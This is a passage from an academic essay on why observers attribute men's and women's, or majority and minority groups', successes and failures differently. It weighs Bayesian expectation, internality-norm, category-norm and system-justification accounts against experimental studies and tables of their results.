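If observers really reason in this way, good enough evidence about an individual should outweigh what they believe about the group. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study this kind of judgement in the labour market. In their model, an employer estimates a worker's productivity from the worker's group and from a signal such as a test result:

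estimate = (*τμ* + *ηs*) / (*τ* + *η*)

Here *μ* is the employer's belief about the group's average, and *s* is the individual's result. The weight *τ* is larger when the employer thinks the group's members are more alike, and *η* is larger when the employer trusts the result more. The estimate is a weighted average of *μ* and *s*, so the group matters less as the evidence about the individual improves.

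The "top 2%" record removed the gap between the man and the woman, as this formula predicts. The "top 25%" record fits the formula less well, because weaker evidence should still have helped the woman somewhat. Heilman and Haynes think students virtually ignored it when they judged a woman. Her competence rating was a little higher than with no record, but her ratings for influence and leadership were a little lower. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in their judgments.

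A defender of ordinary inference could also reply that the students trusted a favourable report less when it was about a woman, so that *η* was smaller for her. This would be consistent with the formula, but it adds a second stereotype, about evidence. If a defender may choose whatever level of trust fits the ratings, hardly any result could count against the account. It would be better to measure the beliefs separately, as Morris and Larrick did in their version of the Castro study.

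Even someone who revises their beliefs correctly can take a long time to recognize the ability of a person from a low-expectation group. In the first Bayesian example, a student from group B reaches 0.857 after winning two independent contests, still slightly below the 0.875 that a student from group A reaches after one. After three wins each, the gap shrinks to about four percentage points. But if a teacher picks competitors by how skilled they seem, the student from group B may never enter three contests.

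People's explanations of their own results offer another test, since someone with low expectations should attribute a success to something temporary, such as luck. Frieze, Whitley, Hanusa and colleagues pooled 21 studies of how men and women explain their own successes and failures in *Assessing the theoretical models for sex differences in causal attributions* (1982). One model they tested, that women have lower expectations of themselves, fit the results poorly. Men attributed both their successes and their failures less to luck than women did. If men had expected to succeed, failure should have surprised them, and they should have blamed it on bad luck more often than women did. This doesn't refute the account for observers, who may have different motives when they judge somebody else, but it makes it harder to believe that expectations alone determine how people explain results.

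### Where the expectations come from

The expectation account explains unequal attribution by unequal expectations, but a critic can fairly ask where those expectations come from. Some observers lack information. Others exaggerate a real difference. Bohren and colleagues mention an example from earlier work on stereotypes, in which someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states might conclude that most Floridians are old. They also point out that people who act on a false belief may never discover that it is false. For example, an employer who doesn't hire from a group sees none of its members at work.

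Experience can even create the false belief. In the earlier case, where 70% of both groups are skilled but obstacles reduce group B's success rates to 70% for skilled members and 10% for unskilled ones, 52% of group B succeed on average, compared with 72% of group A. An observer who has counted these results accurately but doesn't know about the obstacles will assume that both groups had group A's chances and infer that about 37% of group B are skilled, which is close to the low prior of 0.40 from the first example. Watching another thousand competitors wouldn't correct this estimate, because group B would go on succeeding 52% of the time.

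An observer who doesn't know about the obstacles therefore undervalues a success achieved despite them, and also judges the next member of group B from a lower prior. Telling the observer about the obstacles after the prior has formed would only partly correct this, as the last row of the table of beliefs shows. The observer would then make allowances for group B but still think that fewer of its members are skilled, so both halves of unequal attribution would persist, though more weakly.

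### Accurate and inaccurate group beliefs

Economists have a related debate about why employers treat equally qualified people differently. They distinguish taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of a group, from statistical discrimination, in which employers can't observe a person's productivity and so rely on beliefs about the person's group. Economists have usually assumed that these beliefs are correct, and some call statistical discrimination "efficient". Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that only seven tested whether inaccurate beliefs might be responsible.

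Skilled members of a group are still at a disadvantage when observers' beliefs about the group are correct. If 40% of group B really are skilled, the observer who gives its winners a 0.667 chance of being skilled is right on average, since about 67 of every 100 winners will be. But each of those 67 receives less credit than an equally skilled winner from group A. Whether the observer deserves blame for that, or for reasoning soundly from a false prior, is a separate question from how the observer reached the conclusion.

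A hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues showed that inaccurate beliefs are easy to mistake for dislike. Some participants, acting as workers, answered a series of questions. Others, acting as employers, then looked at profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. Each profile gave the worker's country (the United States or India), gender, age and irrelevant details such as favourite drinks and films, but not their score. Employers earned more when the workers they hired had answered more questions correctly.

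The employers offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians and to women than to men. The Americans had scored slightly higher than the Indians, though not significantly so. The women had scored lower than the men, but the wage gap was smaller than the score gap. If the employers' beliefs were accurate, these offers would suggest prejudice against Americans and, surprisingly, against men.

Bohren and colleagues also asked the employers how well they thought each group had done. The employers believed that Americans had done much worse than Indians and that women had done only slightly worse than men. These mistaken beliefs explained most of the apparent favouritism towards Indians and much of the gender gap in wages. Deaux and Emswiller's design leaves such beliefs unknown, because a difference in how people explain two performances doesn't show what they expected beforehand.

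After the employers learned the groups' true average scores, their offers to ten more workers moved in the direction the correct figures justified. Bohren and colleagues suggest using this as a general test. People who are merely misinformed should change their behaviour when they receive credible information, while people whose beliefs are a cover for dislike probably won't. But the employers had money at stake and little reason to care whether Americans were good at answering the questions. A manager who has spent years passing women over for promotion may have more to lose by admitting they were just as able.

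## The view that social norms decide which explanations people give

The employers in that experiment earned more by being accurate and didn't have to explain their offers to anyone. Most people explain successes and failures to someone, such as a teacher or manager, who approves of some explanations more than others. They also tend to explain only the results that seem to need explaining. On the norm view, social norms shape both habits. People who explain events by internal causes get more approval because of a norm of internality, and category norms determine which group people treat as the default.

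### Approval for internal explanations

Jellison and Green proposed the norm of internality in 1981, after three studies with students. They used Julian Rotter's questionnaire, in which people choose between internal and external explanations of what happens to them. They concluded that the students valued internal explanations more than those based on the situation, luck or the power of other people.

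Gangloff (2002), in *L'internalité et l'allégeance considérées comme des normes sociales*, summarises later studies, most of them French, that supported the idea. Evaluators judged people who offered internal explanations more likely to succeed professionally and preferred them as job candidates. People trying to make a good impression chose mostly internal answers, and people trying to make a bad one chose mostly external answers, so they evidently knew which explanations others approved of.

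Jean-Léon Beauvois and Nicole Dubois turned the idea into a general theory. Jellison and Green had studied explanations of what happens to people, such as getting a job, and Beauvois added explanations of what people do and feel. Dompnier and Pansu, in *Norme d'Internalité et Unités d'Analyse*, trace the norm to the way institutions evaluate people. A school that ranks its pupils treats their results as information about each of them. "I didn't revise" suits this practice better than "the exam was unfair", because it gives the teacher something to compare between pupils. On this theory, evaluators in liberal, individualistic societies come to prefer people who give the first kind of explanation, for reasons unrelated to how effective those people are, and everyone else comes to find such explanations natural.

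According to *Internality-norm theory in educational contexts*, pupils learn at school to prefer internal explanations, and they use them to present themselves well. Explaining a result by effort improves a pupil's standing more than explaining it by ability, for failures as well as successes. This is compatible with Weiner and Kukla's finding that people punish a failure most harshly when an able person didn't try, because their participants were judging the lack of effort, while the norm concerns the pupil's willingness to admit it. A teacher may be annoyed that a pupil did no work and still think better of the pupil for saying so.

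The theory is also a rival explanation of the correspondence bias. Ross thought that people gave internal explanations because they underrated situations, whereas Beauvois and Dubois think people give them because others value such explanations. A norm seems less able to explain why distracted viewers made too little allowance for the nervous woman's situation. Perhaps distracted people fall back on a well-learned habit, but the norm then works through the same unfinished correction that Gilbert and his colleagues proposed.

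### Internal explanations that nobody likes

The main criticism is that the questionnaires compared attractive internal answers with unattractive external ones. Gangloff argues that the internal answers made people sound conscientious and content with the hierarchy, while the external ones could imply that the hierarchy was to blame. Evaluators might therefore have been rewarding deference to the hierarchy.

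To separate the two, Gangloff wrote "rebellious" internal answers. In one, an employee refuses a course on new technology to avoid being exploited even further. In the external alternative, the employee refuses because new technology is frightening. Gangloff asked 22 managers to rank four people by their chances of professional success, based on answers of this kind. The person who gave only external answers received an average rank of 1.36, where 1 was best. The person who gave only rebellious answers came last in every ranking.

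Gangloff found the same pattern among 253 students, who answered a questionnaire with 12 choices between rebellious and external answers. Those trying to look good chose 3.81 rebellious answers on average, and those trying to look bad chose 10.41. Students asked to be sincere chose 5.2, much closer to the group trying to look good. Either the norm had shaped what they believed, or they were still trying to look good.

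In another study, 12 recruitment consultants and 20 managers recruiting for their own companies ranked candidates for a management job. The consultants placed the deferential and rebellious internal candidates side by side. The managers, who would have to work with the person they hired, consistently put the deferential candidate first and the rebel last. Some said the rebel would turn people against one another or be hard to manage. Gangloff concluded that the real norm is allegiance, which rewards explanations that do not question the social order.

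His questionnaire oddly counts fear of technology as an external cause, though being frightened is as much a fact about the person as resenting exploitation. The managers may simply have preferred a nervous employee to a hostile one. Even so, their rankings show that an internal explanation doesn't guarantee approval.

Florian Delmas reported in 2009 that the internal answers in several standard questionnaires were consistently more positive than the external ones. He suspected that researchers had unknowingly picked attractive internal answers, and he recommended questionnaires in which internal and external answers were equally attractive. Dompnier and Pansu reply that this would make the theory impossible to test. The theory predicts that people value internal explanations more, and making the answers equally attractive would remove that difference.

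The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the original answers were typical. Dompnier and Pansu concede that no questionnaire they knew of had used a representative sample of explanations, and that researchers who write the explanations themselves may unwittingly favour their hypothesis. They propose collecting explanations that people actually give, having others classify them and judge whether they are plausible, and choosing among them at random. This would show whether people value internal explanations more highly on average, but not whether they value them for being internal or for being deferential.

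Gangloff himself later helped test the original idea again. Mazilescu and Gangloff (2017), in *Social utility and desirability of internal and external employees*, asked 170 male employees to imagine a new colleague or subordinate who had given either 12 internal or 12 external explanations of success and failure at work. The employees said whether this person would be pleasant to work with and whether the person would be useful.

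| Judgement of the future colleague | Internal (90 judges) | External (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 43% | 9% |
| Unpleasant | 33% | 38% |
| Useful | 67% | 16% |
| A hindrance | 18% | 33% |

Mazilescu and Gangloff conclude that the employees valued internal colleagues without stigmatising external ones, whom they mostly judged neutrally. This is true of the pleasantness judgments, but when judging usefulness, the employees were significantly more likely to call the external colleague a hindrance.

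Gangloff's earlier criticism still applies to the experiment. The internal colleague thought that capable, hard-working people nearly always achieve their goals. The external colleague believed, among other things, that fate gives people little chance of being hired on a bad day. Many people would rather work with the first colleague because the second sounds superstitious. None of the internal statements was rebellious, so the employees could have been rewarding the internal colleague's acceptance of the way things are.

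Some of the evidence for the norm may also reflect real differences in people's circumstances. Earlier studies had found that managers gave more internal explanations than workers, which fits the idea that people with high standing follow the norm more closely. Gangloff compared 57 men at two industrial companies. At a private company that gave employees a lot of autonomy, managers averaged 17 internal answers and workers 12.4. At a public company that gave employees little autonomy, the averages were 13.6 and 13.5. Managers with few decisions to make may be right to point to circumstances.

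### Does the norm favour one group?

The norm of internality concerns how people explain their own results. It predicts that the woman who won the mathematics competition will make a better impression by crediting her training than by crediting luck. Unequal attribution concerns how an observer explains her win. Norm theorists connect the two by supposing that people treat internal explanations as a sign of worth and expect to hear more of them from people they value.

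Beauvois, Gilibert and colleagues (1998), in *Internality attribution and intergroup relations*, tested this with students and then with employees. Participants chose between internal and external explanations of good and bad events, first for themselves and then as they imagined a member of their own group or of another group would answer. They chose internal explanations more often when answering for themselves or their own group than for the other group, whether the events were good or bad. For the bad events, Pettigrew's theory would instead have predicted that people protect their own group by blaming its failures on circumstances.

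In a study published in 1996, Dubois and Beauvois compared groups of unequal standing, pupils with good and bad school records. They asked the pupils to answer for themselves, as a good or bad pupil would, and as a good or bad pupil would on their behalf. Even the bad pupils' answers favoured the good ones, and the researchers concluded that attributing internal explanations to a group is a way of attributing value to it. However, the good pupils also showed Pettigrew's ultimate attribution error, so the norm can't have been the only influence on them.

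If observers apply this preference to their own explanations, they will give more weight to internal causes for people they value, whether those people succeed or fail. An observer who values men's abilities more might give the man 80 internal points and the woman 60, for both wins and losses. This matches the pattern of unequal attribution for success but reverses it for failure, because the man gets more personal blame than the woman.

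A defender of this view could restrict the norm to good events. Mazilescu and Gangloff describe a study by Grimault in which students judged job candidates by their explanations of four good and four bad situations. The students preferred candidates who gave internal explanations only for the good situations. For the bad ones, they thought the candidate who gave external explanations was more useful. But a norm that applied only to success still wouldn't explain why an observer would blame a woman's loss on her lack of ability and a man's on bad luck.

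We also can't safely infer how people explain a valued person's failure from how they expect that person to explain it. A pupil might expect a good pupil to say "I failed because I didn't work" but privately think the good pupil failed because the exam was unfair. None of these studies shows that the two explanations match.

### The group that needs explaining

Category norms affect an earlier stage, when people decide whose result to explain. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in 1986 that a category brings typical examples to mind, and that people take the features of these examples for granted. *How do we 'other'?* (Hegarty, 2019) illustrates this with a riddle. A boy's father dies in a car accident, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. About half of the people who hadn't heard the riddle before failed to work out that the surgeon was his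 mother. They presumably knew that some surgeons are women, but the word "surgeon" had made them think of a man.

A similar default can shape explanations of group differences. In 1991 Miller and two colleagues asked American students to explain a difference in how men and women voted. The students focused their explanations on women about five times as often as on men. The same difference can be described as "women are more liberal" or "men are more conservative", and each wording suggests that the group it names is the one to explain.

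Peter Hegarty and Felicia Pratto developed this idea into a two-stage model in 2001. Category norms first determine which group people try to explain, and stereotypes then supply the explanation. Suppose someone who treats boys as the default hears that boys and girls have different average scores in mathematics. This person will wonder what is different about girls, draw on beliefs about girls to find an answer, and perhaps never ask what is different about boys.

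Hegarty and Pratto tested the model in three experiments by having 288 participants write explanations of differences between gay and straight men. The participants wrote mostly about gay men. In the first experiment, they wrote about straight men when instructed to, so they could take the other point of view but rarely did so unprompted.

The second experiment identified conditions that removed the imbalance. Participants wrote equally about both groups when the sample contained more gay men than straight men, when more straight men behaved in the way described, and when the difference was among people with AIDS, a group in which participants considered gay men more typical. If dislike of gay men had caused the imbalance, changing the proportion of gay men in the sample should have had little effect. The third experiment examined the second stage. Participants referred to something essential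 about gay men more often when the reported difference matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one.

Miller and his colleagues had suggested that people focus their explanations on the group whose behaviour they think could more easily have been different. Hegarty and Pratto's participants did think gay men's behaviour could more easily have been different, but those who thought so more strongly did not write more about gay men, which counts against the suggestion.

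### Race and the default American

Hegarty later extended the research to race. *Black figures on White ground* (2025) reports five experiments in which 854 American participants explained invented differences between Black and white Americans. The first four took place between 2000 and 2002, mostly with white participants, and the fifth in 2024. In each, the researchers varied which group had the higher result and counted how many attributes of each group the participants mentioned.

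| What participants explained | Participants | References to Black Americans | References to white Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the police | 244 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Success in drug rehabilitation | 55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Donations to charity | 149 | 2.42 | 1.44 |
| Response to a drug (2000–2002) | 121 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Response to a drug (2024) | 285 | 1.28 | 0.18 |

(The figures are averages per explanation. The difference for drug rehabilitation was not statistically significant.)

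Own-group favouritism can't easily explain these results. The 2024 experiment recruited almost equal numbers of Black and white participants, and both groups wrote mainly about Black Americans. Hegarty notes that men and women also refer to women to the same extent when they explain gender differences. In a pilot study for the police experiment, students estimated that 71% of American adults, 73% of white Americans and 47% of Black Americans trusted their local police. The students pictured Americans in general much as they pictured white Americans, and participants in the experiment may have done the same.

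The evidence is mixed on whether group size explains this pattern. If it does, the pattern could be sensible. White Americans are the larger group, so their average is closer to the national one, and someone looking for a cause may do well to start with the smaller group. Hegarty and Pratto had earlier found that reversing the sizes of the samples removed the imbalance for gay and straight men. But in the police experiment, participants also wrote more about Black Americans when 700 of the 1,000 people polled were Black. Group size also can't explain the same pattern for gender, since men and women are about equally numerous.

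The researchers also predicted that participants would focus on whichever group had the more surprising result. The pooled data seem to support this. The tendency to focus on Black Americans was larger when their result was the surprising one (0.86 standard deviations) than when white Americans' result was (0.33). But the first three experiments didn't establish what participants found surprising. The researchers treated failure as surprising in drug rehabilitation and generosity as surprising in donations to charity, and these choices fitted the explanations in each case. The two drug-trial experiments were better, because participants first read that the drug had worked for 60% of patients in a pilot study, and one group then matched this rate while the other did not. Participants focused on Black Americans in both experiments, but surprise made a small difference in the earlier one and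 no significant difference in the larger one in 2024.

### Being explained is not being blamed

Explanations that focus on a group can still cite external causes. In the drug rehabilitation experiment, one participant mentioned poverty and peer pressure, which are external causes in Weiner's scheme, and the coders counted these as references to the group that had relapsed more. Similarly, a person who attributes Black Americans' distrust of the police to police misconduct focuses on Black Americans without blaming them.

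Category norms therefore produce unequal attributions only in combination with stereotypes. If men are the default in mathematics, people may ask what a woman's success or failure has to do with her being a woman, without asking the same about a man. The norm explains why they draw on beliefs about women at all, and stereotyped expectations determine whether they settle on luck, effort or ability.

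It adds less to experiments like Deaux and Emswiller's, because the experimenter has decided whose performance participants must explain, which leaves little for the first stage of the model to explain. A category norm should have more influence when people compare groups in their own words or choose which results to discuss.

People may dislike being the ones who need explaining, even when nobody blames them. Hegarty describes experiments by Susanne Bruckmüller in which left-handed people and single people thought less well of their own groups after writing about how they differed from right-handed people and couples. They thought better of their own groups after writing about how the other group differed.

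Hegarty usually calls the imbalance an asymmetry in reasoning, and has been slow to call it a "bias" because the word is pejorative. He also thinks it matters to establish when the asymmetry doesn't occur. People don't consistently treat the Irish as the group to be explained when comparing them with the British, or the Welsh when comparing them with the English, despite the differences in size and power between these countries. Having less power is evidently not enough to make people treat a group as the one to be explained.

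## The view that the pattern follows and protects power

Power may affect which explanation people choose more than which group they explain. Someone who believes that a factory owner rose through talent, and that the factory's cleaner didn't rise for lack of talent, sees nothing unfair in the gap between their incomes. If that person learned that the owner inherited the factory and the cleaner left school at 14 to support a family, the gap would look more like luck.

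On the power view, unequal attribution makes a hierarchy look deserved because it attributes the dominant group's advantages to merit and the marginalised group's disadvantages to personal defects. These judgements can also produce evidence that seems to support them. For example, if teachers pick boys for more mathematics competitions, boys will win more of them.

### Why would people at the bottom agree?

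People at the top might like such explanations for obvious reasons. Jost and Banaji (1994), in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, asked why people at the bottom accept them too. In earlier theories, people use stereotypes to defend their own position (ego-justification) or their group's (group-justification). Neither theory explains why members of low-status groups often hold unflattering stereotypes of themselves, or why groups with very different interests hold the same stereotypes. In American research from 1982, for example, Black, Hispanic and white participants had much the same stereotypes of one another.

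Jost and Banaji therefore proposed a third process, system justification, in which people defend existing social arrangements even at their own expense. Jost argues that inequality lasts as long as people, including those who lose most by it, think it legitimate. According to Dohmen (2024), Jost wanted to make the Marxist concepts of ideology and false consciousness useful in experimental psychology. In the 1994 article, false consciousness means holding beliefs that go against one's own interests and help keep one disadvantaged. In *Negative Illusions*, Jost adds that the beliefs must be false. This matters because a woman who says she lost a competition for lack of talent may be right, even if saying so harms her prospects.

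Felicia Pratto, who later worked with Hegarty on category norms, developed social dominance theory with Jim Sidanius at about the same time. They argue that societies tend to rank groups, and that widely shared beliefs, which they call legitimising myths, make the ranking seem fair or natural. One example is the belief that people are born into a caste because of their conduct in earlier lives. People also differ in social dominance orientation, which is how much they want some groups to rank above others. Those who score high on it tend to be more racist, sexist and politically conservative.

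A high score can mean that people want their own group on top or that they approve of hierarchy in general. These attitudes support each other in members of a dominant group but conflict in members of a marginalised group. Of the two, only approval of hierarchy in general would lead members of a marginalised group to accept explanations that disfavour them.

### Explanations of poverty

Poverty is the clearest case, because how people explain it affects what they think anyone should do about it. In the 1970s and 1980s, Americans consistently preferred internal explanations, attributing poverty to poor people's lack of ability or effort. Researchers have since shifted these explanations by asking people to list reasons someone might be poor without deserving it, or by having them play an online game about living on a very tight budget. People led towards external explanations were also more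 willing to redistribute wealth. This is good evidence that internal explanations protect inequality.

It is harder to show that poor people share these explanations. Jost and Banaji cite a finding by Ashmore and McConahay that people of higher socio-economic status are more likely to think of the poor as lazy, and acknowledge that this fits ego-justification. In southern California in the mid-1990s, Black and Latino people were more likely than white people to explain poverty by external causes. So were women compared with men, and people with low incomes compared with those who earned more.

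A case from South Africa seems to fit the power view better. Finchilescu (1991), in *Social Identity Theory and Intergroup Attributions*, describes interviews that Seedat and Cloete held in Eldorado Park, a community whose residents the apartheid government classified as coloured. When asked what caused the community's problems, 65% of respondents named causes within the community and only 3% blamed outside causes alone. But when they had to choose between a political theory of social problems in general and one based on mental health, most chose the political one. Evidently people can blame their neighbours for local problems and still think politics is the underlying cause.

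### What would count against simple favouritism

The power view, unlike an explanation based on own-group favouritism, predicts that women will partly share the pattern that disfavours them. A woman who attributes another woman's success to luck and a man's to talent is not favouring her own group.

Even this result would not refute every theory based on group loyalty. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to. Grigoryan, Jones and colleagues point out in *Differentiating Between Belief-Indicative and Status-Indicative Groups Improves Predictions of Intergroup Attitudes* (2023) that the theory also predicts that members of low-status groups will favour their own group less, or even prefer the group above them, when the hierarchy is stable and everyone agrees on it. System justification theory differs in proposing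 that people also want to see the hierarchy as fair.

Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi ran an early test of group attributions in India in 1974. They asked Hindus to explain good and bad acts by Hindus and Muslims, choosing from a list of internal and external causes. The participants gave internal explanations more often for good acts than for bad ones when the person was Hindu, and did the reverse when the person was Muslim. Taylor and Jaggi did not ask any Muslims, so their study can't show whether the minority shared the pattern. Critics objected that participants had rated stereotypes of the two groups beforehand, which may have suggested the answers.

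In 1985, Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward studied how Malays and Chinese explained behaviour by members of each group. In Malaysia, where Malays were the majority and held political power, both groups favoured Malays. In Singapore, where the Chinese were the majority, Malays still favoured Malays, while the Chinese treated both groups alike. The Chinese in Malaysia behaved as the power view predicts, but the Malays in Singapore did not. Jost and Banaji drew on this study when they developed their theory. It is also unclear which group ranked higher in Malaysia, because the Chinese had less political power but were economically successful.

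In *Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups*, Islam and Hewstone found a different asymmetry in Bangladesh. The Muslim majority and the Hindu minority both favoured their own group, but only the Muslims also explained the other group's acts in ways that belittled it. Majority status may have affected how people judged outsiders, but the Hindus did not adopt the majority's view of Hindus.

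Hunter and Stringer gave 114 Northern Irish boys 16 short episodes in which someone with a recognisably Protestant or Catholic name and school treated them well or badly. In one episode, the person either returned a parent's lost wage packet or ran off with it. The Catholic boys chose internal explanations for 60% of good acts by Catholics and 52% of good acts by Protestants. For bad acts, the figures were 42% and 48%. The Protestant boys made almost no distinction between the groups. Their figures were 62% and 64% for good acts, and 50% for bad acts by either group.

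Finchilescu's review adds two North American studies, by Mann and Taylor in Canada and by Stephan in the United States.

| Setting | Higher-ranked group | Lower-ranked group |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Malays favoured Malays | Chinese favoured Malays |
| Singapore | Chinese favoured neither | Malays favoured Malays |
| Bangladesh | Muslims favoured Muslims | Hindus favoured Hindus |
| Northern Ireland | Protestants favoured neither | Catholics favoured Catholics |
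| Canada | English Canadians favoured French Canadians | French Canadians favoured French Canadians |
| United States | White pupils favoured neither | Black and Mexican American pupils favoured their own groups |

(The ranks are approximate, especially in Malaysia.)

The lower-ranked group favoured the group above it in only one of the six settings, and in four the higher-ranked group did not favour itself. A group that feels secure may be more willing to be generous. Hunter and Stringer suggest that the Protestant boys may have credited a few "special" Catholics while keeping a low opinion of the rest, though they admit that they thought of this after seeing the results.

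Hindus are the majority in India and Muslims in Pakistan, which makes the two countries useful to compare. When researchers gave similar stories to 148 Indians and 145 Pakistanis, people favoured their own group more than they belittled the other. In both countries, social dominance orientation, or approval of hierarchy, helped to account statistically for the majority's bias. This supports a link between the two, but it can't show which caused the other.

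Neither side accepts the other's account of communal violence. *Ingroup Bias, Intergroup Contact and the Attribution of Blame for Riots* reports that Hindu and Muslim students mostly blamed individual offenders for a riot when the offenders belonged to their own religion, but blamed the other community when the offenders came from it. In *Intergroup attribution bias in the context of extreme intergroup conflict*, by Amarina, Hornsey and Gallois, 282 Indonesians read about a violent incident in Ambon. Both Christians and Muslims attributed violence more to character when the other side committed it, but only the Christians made more allowance for the situation when their own side did.

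### Conceding ability but not kindness

A defender of the power view could object that most of these studies concern kindness and cruelty, whereas a hierarchy depends more on beliefs about ability. Low-status people might insist they are kinder than their superiors but concede they are less able. Judgements of success and failure are therefore a fairer test of the power view.

The results on ability are mixed. Whitehead, Smith and Eichhorn found in 1982 that Black and white Americans both showed plain favouritism, blaming failure at an intellectual task more on lack of ability when the person belonged to the other race. Hewstone and two colleagues studied German and Turkish adolescents in West Germany. As the power view predicts, the Turks attributed a Turkish pupil's exam success to good luck more than a German pupil's, but the groups' explanations did not differ on ability, effort or the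 difficulty of the exam.

In England, Hewstone and colleagues compared boys at public schools, which charge fees and have high status, with boys at free comprehensive schools. The public schoolboys thought that comprehensive pupils failed through lack of ability and that other public schoolboys failed through lack of effort. The comprehensive pupils did not agree. They tended to attribute a public schoolboy's success to luck, perhaps meaning that he was lucky to have rich parents.

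Pupils with bad school records gave answers that favoured good pupils, even when describing themselves. They are a clearer case of a low-ranked group accepting its rank. However, their rank came from their marks, so those who think that pupils with higher marks are more able may just be reading the marks correctly.

Gender fits the power view best. According to Finchilescu, male and female observers usually agree, and when gender makes a difference, they attribute men's successes to ability more than women's. She found that most explanations of success and failure that favoured a group other than the observer's own came from women. But the expectation account predicts the same pattern, because if women and men grow up with the same stereotypes, they will start with the same low expectations of women and draw the same conclusions.

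Birt Duncan's research shows that a shared stereotype doesn't always lead to a shared attribution. Black participants seem to have shared the stereotype about violence held by the white participants in his earlier study, since both groups judged an ambiguous shove to be more violent when a Black person did it. But the Black participants gave more internal explanations for a white person's shove, while the white participants gave more for a Black person's.

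### Why two groups are not enough

Brauer (2001), in *Intergroup Perception in the Social Context*, argues that studies of two groups can't show which of them is biased. In an invented example, members of the higher-ranking group A give A 80 internal points for a success and B 60, while members of B give each group 70. These ratings could mean that only A's members are biased. They could also mean that everyone agrees A deserves 10 extra points and gives another 10 to their own group, since the two preferences would cancel out for B's members.

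Let *c* be the extra credit that everyone gives A, and let *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> be the extra credit that A's and B's members give their own groups. If we subtract the credit each set of judges gives B from the credit they give A, we get

A's members: *c* + *f*<sub>A</sub> = 20

B's members: *c* − *f*<sub>B</sub> = 0

These two equations have three unknowns, so they have more than one solution. Everyone could favour their own group equally (*c* = 10, *f*<sub>A</sub> = *f*<sub>B</sub> = 10), only A's members could do so (*c* = 0, *f*<sub>A</sub> = 20, *f*<sub>B</sub> = 0), or even only B's members could (*c* = 20, *f*<sub>A</sub> = 0, *f*<sub>B</sub> = 20).

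On the power view, people of every rank give extra credit to those at the top, so it is mainly a claim about *c*. If B's members treat the groups alike, *c* could still be zero. If they prefer A, *c* must be positive, unless they are biased against their own group. Both results rule out simple favouritism, so the Chinese in Malaysia remain a real problem for that explanation.

The same calculation changes how we should read the Northern Irish results. For good acts, the Protestant boys gave Protestants 2 percentage points more internal credit than Catholics, and the Catholic boys gave Protestants 8 points less. Both groups might have favoured their own side by 5 points and also given Catholics 3 extra points. The Catholic boys may therefore have been no more biased than the Protestants. This gives the power view little support, because shared deference to Protestants could be at most 2 points,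 unless the Protestant boys were biased against their own group.

Researchers who study more than two groups can see how people judge two groups they don't belong to. Brauer recruited 24 each of doctors, lawyers, waiters and hairdressers in a German town and asked them to describe the traits of each occupation and rate how warmly they felt towards it from 0 to 100.

| Who was judging | Doctors | Lawyers | Waiters | Hairdressers |
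|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 69 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Lawyers | 58 | 53 | 50 | 51 |
| Waiters | 52 | 44 | 72 | 54 |
| Hairdressers | 57 | 48 | 52 | 68 |

Brauer found no support for the idea that high-status groups are more biased. Favouritism was either equal across ranks or somewhat stronger among the waiters and hairdressers. There is also no sign of a general preference for high status. If we average the ratings each occupation received from the other three, doctors come first with 56, but lawyers come last with 48, behind both low-status occupations.

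However, liking isn't an attribution, and a waiter can dislike lawyers but still think they are clever. Brauer also suspects that the doctors and lawyers held back, because a lawyer who looked down on waiters would seem arrogant. People also choose their occupations, and he accepts that the results might be different for gender or race.

Grigoryan and colleagues offer a reason why results vary so much between groups. They distinguish groups that indicate what people believe, such as religions, from groups that indicate status, such as income groups. In their experiment, 1,281 people in Australia, Armenia, Brazil and India judged fictitious people described by several group memberships at once. Participants preferred people who shared their belief-indicating groups, but on the status-indicating ones they preferred people of higher status. The experiment measured attitudes rather than explanations,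 but if attributions work similarly, studies of religious groups were always likely to find favouritism, and the power view should be tested more on class and education.

### Is there a motive to defend the system?

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears think that social identity theory can explain why low-status people sometimes prefer the group above them, without assuming a separate motive to defend the system. *Pressured to be proud?* (Degner, Flöther and Essien, 2025) summarises their explanation. People may acknowledge that another group has higher status without approving of it, just as supporters of a weak football team can admit that the champions are better. They may also praise the higher-status group as part of a strategy to improve their own group's position.

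Jost's *A quarter century of system justification theory* (2019) replies that people defend the system more when someone criticises or threatens it. It lists 38 experiments of this kind, published between 2005 and 2017. In one, Israelis read that their society was either deteriorating or working well. Those who read that it was deteriorating drew a sharper contrast between Ashkenazi Jews, who have higher status in Israel, and Sephardic Jews. Members of both groups described the Ashkenazim as more intelligent and ambitious and the Sephardim as friendlier.

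If the Sephardic participants were merely acknowledging the status difference, it is unclear why bad news about Israel would have changed their answers. But they were also Israelis, and may have been defending a country they identified with. Social identity theory can accommodate that, because it would still be group loyalty, directed at a larger group.

Experiments on powerlessness are harder for the critics to explain, because someone who feels powerless would seem to have more reason to object to inequality. Jost describes research in which people who had thought hard about feeling powerless became more inclined to see racial disparities in criminal sentencing, unequal wealth and the gender pay gap as legitimate. This happened even when the researchers mentioned discrimination as a possible explanation.

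Degner and colleagues point to the large differences among disadvantaged groups as a problem for Jost. In an earlier analysis of many studies, gay and lesbian participants consistently preferred their own group, overweight participants consistently preferred people who were not overweight, and results for Black Americans were mixed. System justification theorists have suggested that some people hide a preference for the higher-status group because their own group expects them to show pride.

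Degner and colleagues tested this with 606 Americans from the three groups. Groups with stronger norms of pride expressed more preference for themselves, but within each group, people who felt more pressure did not consistently do so. Jost also says that the motive varies with the person and the situation. This is reasonable, but unless the theory predicts which groups will have a strong motive, it can fit almost any pattern of preferences.

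### Helping a hierarchy and being caused by it

An explanation can help to preserve a hierarchy even if people hold it for some other reason. The poverty experiments show that one effect of internal explanations is to reduce support for redistribution. To show that power also causes these explanations, we would need to know how it influences the people who give them.

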